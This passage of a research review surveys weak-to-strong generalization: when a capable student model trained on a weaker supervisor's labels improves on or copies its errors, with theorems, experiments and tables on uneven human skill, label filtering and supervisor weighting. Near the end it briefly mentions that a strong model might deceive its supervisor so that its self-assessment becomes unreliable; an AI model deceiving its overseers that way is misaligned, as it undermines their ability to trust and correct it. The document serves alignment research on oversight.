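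The two sets based on the ceiling model's confidence instead test how far the errors conflict with what the student has already learned. A wrong label contradicts very little if the strong model has low confidence on the question, but if its confidence is high, it can learn the label only by going against what it has already learned. The same set of labels could therefore work well for training one student but mislead another.

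Burns and colleagues point out that choosing random errors would make it trivial to get good results, but that random errors represent human errors poorly.

### Errors the student can reproduce

In another experiment, Burns and colleagues controlled whether the student could copy its supervisor. They recorded the internal activity of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family as it read science questions, producing a long list of numbers for each question. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that weight these numbers and add them up. The supervisor could use only the first part of the list, while the student could use all of it, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly by giving the extra numbers zero weight.

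They compared three kinds of labels:

1. **The supervisor's own labels.** The student did little better than its supervisor. It agreed with the supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it must have been copying errors.
2. **Correct labels with random flips.** These were as accurate as the supervisor's labels, but the student became much more accurate than the labels it had learned from.
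3. **The supervisor's labels with random flips added.** The student recovered to about the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the supervisor's own.

Human labels probably resemble the third kind, with careless slips that a student can average out and mistaken beliefs that it cannot.

In an extreme test on their language tasks, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's label into every question, so a student could match it simply by reading it. With ordinary training, the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, though a few tasks still showed a real gain. The supervisor made the same errors as before, so the drop came from making those errors easy to copy.

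In the main experiments, larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when training data is limited. If so, experiments with small supervisors make copying errors look like less of a problem than it may be with human supervisors, whose errors a large model can probably predict (the imitation saliency problem).

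*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) offers some early evidence that human errors are partly predictable. Pretrained models gave human labelling errors a lower loss than artificial ones, meaning they assigned the wrong labels a higher probability. This doesn't show that a student would learn to make the same errors, because the paper used the losses to find bad labels, not to train a student on them.

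### When the errors gather in one skill

A student can recognise a question's subject about as easily as its length, so it can learn to treat contract law differently from poetry. This does harm only when most of the labels in a subject are wrong, or when the mistakes follow a rule the student can learn, such as preferring the more formal-sounding clause. If a supervisor is right about contract law 60% of the time and its mistakes are scattered, the student may still end up far better than its supervisor.

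Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a mathematical account of when a student corrects its labels. They divide the questions into groups with the same true answer, and can divide them further if necessary. Correction depends on three conditions:

- Fewer than half of the labels in each group are wrong.
- Wrongly labelled questions have many correctly labelled neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same text.
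- The student usually gives neighbouring questions the same answer.

Under these conditions, a student that reproduced a wrong label would also have to get many neighbouring examples wrong that were labelled correctly. It would then fit the labels badly overall, so training favours the correct answer.

In one experiment, the supervisor was a crude rule that labelled a film review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if the reverse was true. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model. Among negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student 4%. Among positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student 35%. (The student's figures are the worst of five runs.) The same student therefore improved on its supervisor for negative reviews but not for positive ones. The rule's higher error rate on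 positive reviews may not be the only reason, because wrongly labelled positive reviews also had weaker links to correctly labelled ones.

In the four-skill example, a supervisor that is 70% accurate on every skill can meet the first of Lang and colleagues' conditions on all four. The human meets it on A and B but not on C, where half of the labels are wrong, or on D, where 60% are wrong. Lang and colleagues' guarantee therefore does not cover C or D, though a student will not necessarily fail on them.

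### Misfit and improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on how much a student improves. In their setting the answers are numbers, such as the quality score of a reply, and error is the average squared distance from the true answer. They define the misfit as the average squared distance between the student's answers after training and the supervisor's labels. Under certain assumptions,

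student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

A student that fits its supervisor's labels badly thus improves on the supervisor by at least the amount of the misfit. The proof is a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Each possible way of answering the questions is a point in space, and the squared distance between two points is the error of one relative to the other. The ways of answering that the student could learn form a region, and training moves the student to the point in that region nearest to the supervisor.

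In the simplest case, the region is a straight line and the truth lies on it. The student is the point on the line closest to the supervisor, so the path from the supervisor to the student meets the line at a right angle, and the supervisor, the student and the truth form a right triangle. The supervisor's error is the squared length of the longest side, so by the Pythagorean theorem it equals the misfit plus the student's error.

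Suppose the supervisor is 1 unit from the truth along the line and 2 units away from the line. Its error is 1² + 2² = 5. The student ends at the nearest point on the line, with a misfit of 4 and an error of 1. If the supervisor is instead 2 units from the truth along the line and 1 unit away from the line, its error is still 5, but the misfit is 1 and the student's error is 4.

The theorem fits the probe experiment well. When the student could reproduce everything the supervisor did, there was almost no misfit and almost no improvement. When the errors were random, the student could not fit them and was far better than its labels. The theorem also fits Goel and colleagues' finding that students gain more from supervisors that are less like them.

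A developer can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers, which makes the result attractive for supervising superhuman models. But it guarantees an improvement only if three assumptions hold:

- The truth is among the things that the student can learn.
- Training finds the best fit to the supervisor's labels.
- The student's region is convex, meaning that it contains every point on a straight line between any two of its points.

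The last assumption holds when the developer trains only the final layer of a network. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for cases where the student can closely but not exactly represent the truth and sees a limited number of labels, but its extra error terms can cancel the improvement. If the student can't come close to representing the truth, a large misfit may just mean the student is bad at the task.

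### Equal error, unequal students

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, drop the assumption that the student can learn the truth, and they allow for several supervisors. In the main case the student can learn any weighted sum of a fixed set of features, and training finds the one closest to the labels. Its risk, meaning its average squared error, is then exactly

student's risk = floor + the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

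The floor is the student's risk when it learns from correct labels, so it plays the same role as the strong ceiling. Training filters out the rest of the supervisor's error because the student cannot represent it. A student therefore improves on its supervisor only if this filtered error is larger than the floor.

Li and Cai illustrate this with a case in which the floor is 2. There are two supervisors, one with a squared error of 8 and the other with a squared error of 2, so their average error is 5. In each of two scenarios the student can represent the whole of one supervisor's error and none of the other's:

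| Scenario | Supervisor's error | Can the student represent it? | Student's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large error filtered out | 8 | No | 2 |
| | 2 | Yes | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| | Average 5 | | Average 3 |
| Large error passed on | 8 | Yes | 2 + 8 = 10 |
| | 2 | No | 2 |
| | Average 5 | | Average 6 |

The supervisors are equally accurate in both scenarios, but training lowers the average error from 5 to 3 in one and raises it to 6 in the other. When the student filters out the large error, the less accurate supervisor trains the better student (a risk of 2 instead of 4), so a developer who chose supervisors by accuracy would choose the worse one.

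More detail about the supervisors' errors may not help a developer predict the student's risk. Li and Cai prove that even if the developer knew the size of every supervisor's error and how far each pair of supervisors erred in the same direction, the student's risk could still lie anywhere between the floor and the floor plus the whole error. This result requires enough separate features both inside and outside the student's reach. Weighting supervisors by accuracy can also make the student's risk above the floor arbitrarily many times larger than it would be under the best weighting.

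How often this happens in practice is unknown. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.34 when the supervisors' errors had a pattern and 0.70 when the errors had none. But Li and Cai constructed these supervisors themselves and leave real ones to future work.

The formula suggests one reason to worry about uneven human skill. If a large student model represents the subject of a question internally, it can probably also represent an error that covers a whole subject, so it would learn that error. It would mostly not learn careless slips scattered over many subjects. A small model with the same accuracy as the human is not necessarily a better supervisor, because its errors also have patterns, and the students in the main weak-to-strong experiments copied some of them.

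### Why unlabeled data cannot settle it

Li and Cai prove that a developer who has no questions with known correct answers may be unable to tell which supervisor is better. This can happen even if the developer collects unlimited labels and trains many students on them.

In their example, each question has three features, *u*, *z* and *v*. Each is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the others. The student can use *u* and *z* but not *v*.

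- Supervisor 1 answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*, and its student learns 2*u* + *z*.
- Supervisor 2 answers −2*u* + *z* − *v*, and its student learns −2*u* + *z*.
- The truth is either ½*u* + *v* or the exact opposite, −½*u* − *v*.

The developer sees the same questions, labels and students whichever truth holds. An answer's error is the sum of the squared coefficients of the difference between the answer and the truth. If the truth is ½*u* + *v*, supervisor 1 is off by 1.5*u* + *z*, so its error is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25.

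| | Truth is ½*u* + *v* | Truth is −½*u* − *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1's error | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student's risk | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2's error | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student's risk | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight on supervisor 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The developer should rely more on supervisor 1 if the first truth holds and more on supervisor 2 if the second holds. It is also unclear whether to train a student at all, because training on supervisor 1's labels raises the error by 1 point under the first truth and lowers it by 3 points under the second.

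Weighting the supervisors equally is the safest choice when no correct answers are available. The student's risk is then 2.25 whichever truth holds, compared with 2 for the best weights, and no other method can guarantee a smaller loss. Comparing the supervisors' labels shows how their errors differ but not which errors they share.

### What a few correct labels can do

In this example, one correct answer is enough to show which truth holds. On a question where *u* and *v* are both +1, the correct answer is 1.5 under one truth and −1.5 under the other.

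Real problems have many more possibilities, but the number of correct labels they require may still be modest. Li and Cai show that a developer can use a random sample of correct labels to choose the weights, with

expected extra risk ≤ V × (number of supervisors − 1) / (number of correct labels)

With five supervisors and 400 correct labels, the extra risk compared with the best possible weights is at most 1% of V, where V is an upper limit on the average squared size of the correct answers. This 1% bound does not depend on how many features the student has, so a larger student does not need more correct labels to meet it.

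Deciding whether a student will improve on its supervisor is a separate problem. It can take many more labels when the difference between the two is small, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

Random sampling can also miss a rare skill. If 1% of questions are about drug doses, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none (0.99¹⁰⁰). Li and Cai show that such gaps can keep the extra risk high when errors in the rare area are large. A developer who suspects raters are weak on drug doses would do better to sample that subject deliberately.

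The harder problem with uneven human skill is getting correct labels for C and D, where the human is at chance or below. The developer would need another source, such as a specialist, an experiment or an outcome that becomes known later. Li and Cai's result reduces the number of trustworthy labels needed, but not to zero. They show that knowing exactly how each supervisor was trained can sometimes replace some of these labels, but nobody has a formula for how a human rater learned to judge. A practical filter that picks out good labels without any correct ones must also rely on some further assumption.

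### Students that learn new features

Li and Cai's results apply to squared error and to linear students, which combine a fixed set of features. They also require the same student and training settings for every supervisor. The proofs rely on the fact that training such a student on a mixture of two supervisors' labels gives the same result as training a student on each supervisor's labels and mixing the two students. The results don't cover Burns and colleagues' main experiments, which fine-tuned whole networks on two-choice questions and so changed the features as well as how the model combines them. Li and Cai's own experiments all use synthetic data.

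Theories in which students learn new features suggest that a student can do better than chance even when its labels are no better than chance. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) studies examples that can contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both. For instance, a picture of a dog may show its face, its tail or both. The weak model can learn only the easy signal, so it is right half the time on examples with only the hard signal, like the human on skill C.

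The idealized student would also score 50% on those examples. But Oh and colleagues prove that with enough data, a nonlinear student can reach almost zero error on them. It can learn the hard signal from examples that contain both signals, which the supervisor usually labels correctly by using the easy one. This works only if such examples make up a large enough share of the data. In their experiments, the student lost the benefit if training continued until it fitted every label, and its error rose nearly to the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues' students overfitted similarly but less severely.

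*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) describes a related mechanism in which the student learns easy features from the supervisor and draws on its pretraining for the hard ones. When the supervisor is a human with uneven skills, it therefore matters how often a question combines a skill they have with one they lack. A medical question that a rater can judge partly by common sense might help the student more than a purely technical one.

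None of this covers skill D, where the labels are wrong more often than right. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a student that changes its features over many steps of training, which is closer to fine-tuning a language model. But they assume a supervisor that specialises in the task and is nearly correct on it, much like the human on skills A and B, and the supervisor's error limits the accuracy they can guarantee for the student.

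## Whether reliable labels in one skill improve another

In the four-skill example, the hopeful view depends partly on whether good labels on A and B, which the human judges well, also improve the student on C and D, which the human judges badly.

### Training on easy questions only

One way to test this is to leave out the unreliable labels, as Burns and colleagues did in an appendix on what they call easy-to-hard generalization. A weak supervisor will probably label easy questions well and hard ones badly, and a student could learn that pattern. So they trained models only on easy questions, with correct labels, and tested them on harder ones.

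For chess, Burns and colleagues could use human difficulty ratings. The website Lichess treats each attempt at a puzzle as a game between the person and the puzzle, and gives both an Elo rating, so a puzzle that strong players fail to solve ends up with a high rating. Burns and colleagues counted puzzles rated above 2000 as hard. They trained models on puzzles rated below various cut-offs between 800 and 1300, then compared them with the same models before this training.

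The trained models did better on average, even when they had practised only on puzzles rated 800 or lower. The improvement often extended to puzzles rated 1500 or higher. On the hard puzzles, however, they did about as well as the untrained models or slightly worse.

The models had seen games in pretraining by players rated 1800 or above, so they had some skill to lose at hard positions. In Moniri and Hassani's theory, too much training on a teacher's labels can similarly make the student forget a hard feature it learned in pretraining. Training a model on A and B for too long might therefore make it worse at C and D, even if every label was correct.

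The language tasks came without difficulty ratings, so Burns and colleagues used model size to measure difficulty. They trained models of several sizes on correct labels and defined a question's difficulty as the smallest model size at which that model and every larger one answered correctly. For example, if only the second smallest of four models answers incorrectly, the difficulty is the size of the third smallest.

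Every cut-off used the same number of training examples. Leaving out harder questions generally lowered accuracy, even though all the labels were correct. Large models trained on easy questions still often did well.

### Easy for whom

Burns and colleagues warn that a chess puzzle that is easy for people can be hard for a model, and vice versa. To approximate how hard the language questions are for people, they had GPT-4 repeatedly pick the easier of two questions and converted its choices into Elo ratings. They compared these ratings with human ratings, where available, and with the confidence of weak models. The measures agreed better on reasoning tasks such as mathematics than on some language tasks. GPT-4 tended to rate long questions as harder, but a long question may be easy for a small model because it supplies more context.

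A small model and the human supervisor it stands in for might both be reliable only on easy questions, but the questions that are easy for the model could be quite different from those that are easy for the person. A student would then get different training from each, even if every label it saw was correct.

Two studies from 2024 reached different conclusions about how well models trained on easy data do on hard tasks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used questions ranging from third-grade science to college subjects and measured difficulty in seven ways, six of them based on people. Models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. The researchers add that easy data may be the better choice, because hard data costs more to collect and contains more errors.

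Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, found less transfer in models that write out solutions to mathematics problems. These models performed worse when they were trained on easy problems and tested on hard ones, or the reverse. Reward models trained on easy problems transferred better and could help a model solve harder ones. This is encouraging for supervision, since a reward model judges answers rather than producing them.

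Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, suspected that human ratings of difficulty had caused some of the disagreement. They rated the questions in six benchmarks using the results of thousands of models, with a formula from educational testing:

chance that a model answers correctly = 1 / (1 + e^−(model's ability − question's difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. Kordi and colleagues chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the recorded answers. They then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained seven models on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

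Training helped most on questions about as difficult as the training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, a model trained on the easiest group of questions did well on the neighbouring groups but poorly on the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large, models sometimes did worse than before training. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

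Some of these groups were very small. The ARC science benchmark had 1,170 questions, or 117 per group. The models had also already learned to follow instructions before the experiment. Both facts limit how much any training could have helped. But the decline with distance appeared across models and benchmarks, so small groups are unlikely to explain all of it.

Kordi and colleagues also found that a question's difficulty for humans was mostly unrelated to its difficulty for models. The number of steps in a solution correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. Questions from higher school grades were not consistently harder for models.

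This may help reconcile their results with those of Hase and colleagues. Questions that people find easy include many that models find hard, so a student trained on them practices at more levels of model difficulty than one trained on questions that models find easy. If this is right, a person's reliable labels may carry over further than a small model's, and experiments with small supervisors would understate the benefit. The chess results are a reason for caution, because those ratings came from people and the gains still ran out.

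In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later tested what happens when something other than truth stands out in the harder data. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then applied the classifiers to harder material, alongside methods that used no labels.

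One test used political statements, each labeled for whether it was true and for its political leaning. Most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt was about truth. No method, including those that learned from easy labels, did reliably well across the tests. Statements about numbers have no political leaning, so correct labels on them can't teach a model to ignore political leaning. Similarly, if people are misled on skill D by a cue that never appears in A or B, perfect labels on A and B would give the student no training in ignoring that cue.

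### Eight skills in one student

Easy and hard chess puzzles still belong to the same skill. Zhou, Shen and Cheng (2025) come closer to the question about A, B, C and D in *Weak to Strong Generalization for Large Language Models with Multi-Capabilities*. They trained a student on eight datasets at once, covering mathematics, the timing of events, robot planning, fact-checking, common sense, logic, elementary facts and science.

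For each skill, the researchers trained a small Qwen-1.5 model, the supervisor, on correct labels and used its answers to train a larger one, the student. The supervisors had 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters, and the students had 1.8, 4 and 7 billion. With the smallest supervisor, ordinary training recovered about 30% of the gap. Training the student first on all the labels and then on a subset chosen by a reward model raised this to about 50%.

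They also ran three comparisons that bear on transfer:

- **One student or eight.** A single student trained on all eight skills did about as well on average as eight students trained on one skill each.
- **Worse labels for some skills.** They replaced the mathematics labels with those of a smaller model. In a separate run they did the same for common sense and logic. The student's scores on the remaining skills hardly changed.
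- **No labels for some skills.** They removed the same datasets entirely. Again, the remaining skills hardly changed.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the skills are relatively independent in this kind of training. If a human labels A and B well but C and D badly, the bad labels might do little damage to the model's skill at A and B, but the good labels might not help much with C and D either.

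When the researchers removed the mathematics labels, they reported how the student did on the other seven skills but not on mathematics. The mathematics score would have shown directly whether training on seven skills improves an eighth, and it is the result most needed to support the hopeful view.

Results on robot planning suggest that better labels in other skills may not be enough to improve a weak one. When the 1.8-billion-parameter model supervised the 4-billion-parameter model, the student scored above 70% on fact-checking and science, where the labels were better, but below 5% on planning. However, the planning task requires a sequence of actions and gives no credit unless the whole answer is right, so the low score may be a poor measure of how much the student understood.

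The datasets also require different kinds of answers, including numbers, choices and sequences of actions. A student can't learn one dataset's answer format from another, which may make the skills look more separate than they are. A reward model that always chooses between two replies would not have this problem, so its skills might affect one another more.

### When the supervisor meets unfamiliar cases

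A supervisor, like the student, may have to apply a skill learned in one area to another. A radiologist who is used to one type of scanner may misread images from another, and the student then learns from the incorrect labels.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues tested this with image classifiers. They trained the supervisor on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs degraded in one of 19 ways. They trained the student on those labels and tested it on images degraded in the same way. In 11 of the 19 cases, the student did worse than its supervisor.

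This is a reason not to assume that a student will automatically improve on its labels. The supervisor was still the less capable model, so the student had room to improve on it, but the supervisor was now labelling images unlike those it had learned from.

Jeon and colleagues tried to repair the problem by using several supervisors and learning how much weight to give each one. Their method, RAVEN, has three steps:

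1. Train several copies of the small model from different random starting points. Each learns slightly different things, and their accuracy varies more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.
2. Train the student on the images that all the supervisors label the same way, giving each supervisor equal weight.
3. Train on all the images, alternately updating the student and the weights so that the student's answers and the combined labels move closer together.

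They tested RAVEN on animals photographed by cameras in new locations, tissue samples from new hospitals and satellite images from new time periods. With three supervisors, the accuracies were:

| | Animals | Tissue | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.8% | 66.9% | 26.2% |
| Student of one supervisor | 46.8% | 67.8% | 25.7% |
| Student of three, equal weights | 49.4% | 72.2% | 27.5% |
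| Student of three, learned weights | 52.8% | 73.7% | 29.5% |
| Strong ceiling | 94.8% | 97.9% | 59.7% |

Learned weights beat equal weights by 1.5 to 3.4 points on all three datasets. But most of the damage from unfamiliar cases remained, with the student still 24 to 42 points below its ceiling.

In most cases the supervisor with the highest weight was the most accurate, although the method used no correct labels to set the weights. The theory of weighting supervisors implies that this can't always work, since errors the supervisors share may be impossible to detect without some correct answers.

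The problem was smaller with preference data. Jeon and colleagues trained small supervisors to judge which replies were more helpful, then had them judge which were less harmful. Another AI model compared the resulting students' replies with reference replies. A student of one supervisor won 61.4% of these comparisons, and learned weights raised this to 64.0%. When the supervisors were trained directly on harmlessness, the corresponding figures were 61.5% and 63.6%.

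A supervisor's skill at judging helpfulness appeared to carry over almost completely to judging harmlessness, but the comparison favours the transferred supervisors because their students had three times as much training data. Judging helpfulness and judging harmlessness are also closely related skills, unlike judging a reply's tone and checking a drug dose.

RAVEN gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset. That suits a group in which some members are better than others overall, but a supervisor with uneven skill needs a high weight on A and B and a low one on C and D. Jeon and colleagues also tried setting a separate weight for every question. This is more flexible, but it performed worse, and they suspect the weights were too hard to learn.

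### Specialists who cover for one another

If good labels on one skill don't improve another, a developer could use a different supervisor for each skill, such as a doctor to label medical questions and a lawyer to label legal ones. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) tested this idea on images.

Liu and Alahi divided ImageNet's 1,000 kinds of object among two, four or eight specialists. With eight, each specialist covered 125 kinds. The specialists were small models, and the student was a much more capable one. Nobody told the student which specialist to trust on a given image. It learned first from a generalist supervisor, then trained on each image using the label from the specialist whose answer was closest to its own best guess. The process repeated with narrower specialists. They also discarded labels that differed too much from the student's predictions.

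If someone who knew the right answers had assigned the specialists, each doubling of their number would have raised label accuracy by more than five points. When the student assigned them, the gain was about two-thirds as large. With eight specialists and the filtering, the method recovered more than 15% more of the gap than a single supervisor did. The improvement was similar on a second dataset, where specialists covered styles such as sketches, paintings and photographs.

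Part of the gain on ImageNet probably comes from how the experiment divides the work. Choosing the right specialist out of eight rules out seven-eighths of the possible answers, leaving that specialist only 125 to choose from. Assigning a doctor to judge whether a treatment is safe doesn't narrow the possible answers in this way.

The method also relies on the student to identify roughly what each input is. On skill D, a student that had learned the human's misleading cue might choose the specialist who made the same mistake. Jeon and colleagues later tried a version of co-supervised learning on the animal, tissue and satellite images, with supervisors each trained on data from different locations, hospitals or periods. The student averaged 47.4%, the same as its supervisors, while RAVEN's student averaged 51.2%.

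### One student that surpassed four specialists

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain with language models. The researchers trained four 4-billion-parameter specialists, each on a different type of logic or number puzzle, and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter student. The student outperformed every specialist on that specialist's own type of puzzle.

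But it had more than the specialists to learn from. A program checked each of the student's answers, and training rewarded the correct ones. The specialists influenced how the student changed in response to those rewards:

1. The student attempts a puzzle, and the program marks the answer.
2. The mark determines an ordinary training update, which makes successful answers more likely and failed ones less likely.
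3. Comparing the specialist with the same model before its puzzle training shows which next words that training made more or less likely. This gives a direction of change.
4. The method strengthens the part of the ordinary update that lies along this direction, whether it follows the specialist or opposes it.

As a formula,

new update = ordinary update + λ × (part of the ordinary update along the specialist's direction)

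The default λ is 0.5. The specialist can make the student learn faster, but it can't pull the student towards an answer that the program has marked wrong. If all of the student's attempts at a puzzle get the same mark, the ordinary update is zero and the specialist adds nothing.

Park and colleagues also trained students with the specialists alone and with the checking program alone. The students' scores are averages over five points during training:

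| Source of training | Knights and Knaves | Quantum Lock | String Manipulation | Countdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (The specialists themselves) | 57.5% | 46.6% | 32.0% | 42.5% | 44.7% |
| Specialists only | 57.1% | 37.7% | 35.5% | 42.1% | 43.1% |
| Checking only | 64.9% | 43.9% | 35.9% | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| Both, with the new method | 80.7% | 59.7% | 39.7% | 55.0% | 58.8% |

With only the specialists' help, the student about matched them, but it passed their average with the program's checks alone. The specialists did add something, since the combination beat checking alone by 11 points. But the student went further because the program supplied correct judgements. A developer would not have such a program for work where human judgement fails, and if one existed for skill D, the human's poor labels on D would hardly matter.

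The results do contain some evidence of transfer between skills, although Park and colleagues do not discuss it in these terms. They also trained separate students on one puzzle each. The combined student had twice as many updates, but only a quarter of each one went to any given puzzle, so it had half as much practice on each. It still did better on average:

| Source of training | Four separate students | One combined student |
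|---|---|---|
| Specialists only | 42.8% | 43.1% |
| Checking only | 41.8% | 47.7% |
| Both, with the new method | 55.2% | 58.8% |

Practice on the other puzzles seems to have made up for the lost practice, and with checking it seems to have more than made up for it. This is a better sign for the hopeful view than the independence that Zhou and colleagues found. The benefit was uneven, since with the new method the combined student was slightly worse at String Manipulation. The untrained student scored only 5% on average, so some of the benefit may also come from learning how to present an answer at all, which all four puzzles may require.

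Every puzzle also had its own reliable feedback, so the combined student never had to improve on one puzzle using only what it had learned from the other three.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to compare a uniformly weaker supervisor with an unevenly skilled one of the same overall accuracy. The closest is the label-flipping experiment by Burns and colleagues, but it varied where the errors fell within one dataset at a time, not across skills.

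The four-skill example suggests how a direct test could work. Researchers could train copies of one strong model on three sets of labels:

- labels that are 70% accurate on every skill
- labels with the human's accuracies of 95%, 95%, 50% and 40%
- the human's labels on A and B only

Comparing the first two students would show whether uneven skill matters. Comparing the third student's scores on C and D with the untrained model's would show how much reliable labels on other skills can help. If the second student did worse on C and D than the third, the human's labels on those skills would be doing more harm than good.

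The small specialists that Park and colleagues trained could supply the uneven labels cheaply, because each is good at one puzzle and could also label the other three. Their errors would still be model errors, so a convincing test would also need labels from people.

In a small experiment, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used labels from five human annotators on a task that people do badly and at which the researchers considered the model far better. The labels were 53.8% accurate on the 48 training examples, close to the human's 50% on skill C. Showing the model these labels in its prompt failed to bring out its full ability. The annotators supplied no labels for any skill they were good at, so the experiment could not test whether such labels would have helped.

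## Whether trustworthy labels can be identified

In the four-skill example, a developer who knew the human's profile could keep the labels on A and B and get labels for C and D elsewhere. But the developer sees only 4,000 labels that all look alike, so the human's strengths are of little use unless the developer can separate the good labels from the bad ones. Li and Cai proved that labels alone may not be enough even to tell which of two supervisors is better, so any filter needs some correct answers or an assumption about where supervisors go wrong.

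### Keeping the most confident labels

The simplest assumption is that supervisors are more confident when they are right. OpenAI's original weak-to-strong experiments included students trained on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class on which the small model was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate. It stopped helping once their accuracy reached 70% to 80%, on both language tasks and chess puzzles.

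The problem with the filter more likely comes from discarding at least four-fifths of the data, which leaves mostly easy questions, than from the small models' confidence. That confidence was usually well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers a model gave with 80% confidence were right. A student can average out scattered errors without help, so filtering is worth the lost data only when errors are very common.

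The human in the example also averages 70%, but 1,100 of the 1,200 errors are on C and D. If the human were more confident on the skills where they were more accurate, a filter could remove nearly all the errors by discarding the less confident half of the labels. But on D the human follows a misleading cue and may feel quite sure of the answer. The filter would then keep those labels and discard the less confident guesses on C.

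### Asking the student what it knows

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, look at the student's knowledge instead of the supervisor's. Their method has three steps:

1. **Learn what the student knows.** They gave the strong model science questions from a dataset called ARC, compared its answers with the correct ones, and trained it to predict which questions it would get right. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".
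2. **Use the student's own answers.** On a new task, the student ignores the supervisor's label and trains on its own answer whenever P(IK) is above 0.8.
3. **Adjust the remaining labels.** On all other questions, the target is 90% the supervisor's label and 10% an average of the labels on similar questions, some of which the student answered itself.

They tested the method on three of the original language tasks, with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student and two different supervisors. The PGRs were:

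| Supervisor | Training method | Science (SciQ) | Yes/no reading (BoolQ) | Common sense (CosmosQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 46.0% | 3.9% | 21.4% |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 61.0% | −10.8% | 27.5% |
| GPT-2 | Selective | 64.8% | 14.9% | 35.2% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion | Ordinary | 44.8% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion | Confidence loss | 59.4% | 32.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen, 1.8 billion | Selective | 70.8% | 40.7% | 44.6% |

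The selective method also beat four other ways of training on weak labels, though in one case by less than a tenth of a point of accuracy.

Not all of the gain came from selecting labels. With the Qwen supervisor, Lang, Huang and Li also gave a student the same extra training on ARC without using P(IK) to choose its labels. That student's PGR was already 64.4% on science, 33.1% on yes/no reading and 29.7% on common sense. The extra training relies on correct answers, which aren't available in ordinary weak-to-strong training.

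The correct answers can come from a different subject, but only if P(IK) still works on the new one. A common measure of this is AUROC, the chance that a question the model can answer gets a higher score than one it can't, where guessing gives 50%. After training on ARC, P(IK) reached 89% on the other science questions and 80% on common sense, but 48% on school mathematics. Training it on mathematics questions raised the mathematics figure only to 69%.

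The method also doesn't test whether the supervisor knows the answer. On skill A, where the student is 90% accurate, it would replace many of the human's better labels with the student's. On skill D it would help a great deal, but only by relying on the AI's judgement where nobody can check it. Lang, Huang and Li themselves warn that P(IK) may be unreliable if a strong model deceives its supervisor.

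### Agreement among supervisors

A developer with several supervisors can also look at how often they agree. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) do this for biological reasoning, such as working out whether switching off one gene affects another. They train a reward model to grade each step of an argument, using weak labels from two kinds of source. Some labels come from language models that judge the step directly. Others are based on how often models reach the known final answer when they continue the argument from that step several times.

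Chan and colleagues give each step two reliability scores. One measures how far the supervisors agree on that step, and the other how far they agree on the 20 most similar steps. The two scores divide the steps into four groups, from agreement on both to agreement on neither. The method balances the training data across the groups and can leave out a group's labels. Chan and colleagues report competitive results with fewer labelled steps.

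The theoretical guarantee assumes that a label's reliability score equals its real chance of being correct. This assumption fails when supervisors share a mistaken belief, such as one caused by the misleading cue on skill D, because their wrong labels then look like the most reliable ones in the dataset.

### Routing between people and AI

Instead of filtering one supervisor's labels, a developer can choose between a person's answer and an AI's on each question, which is called hybridization or routing. Computer scientists study this as selective prediction, in which a model declines to answer when it is unsure, and as learning to defer, in which a model learns which questions to pass to a person.

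Shi and colleagues write the result of routing as a simple sum:

accuracy = AI's accuracy + AI errors that the human corrects − correct AI answers that the human replaces

Choosing between the human's answer and the AI's affects accuracy only when exactly one of them is right. A perfect router would choose the right answer whenever either gave it, so its accuracy would be the AI's accuracy plus the share of questions on which only the human is right.

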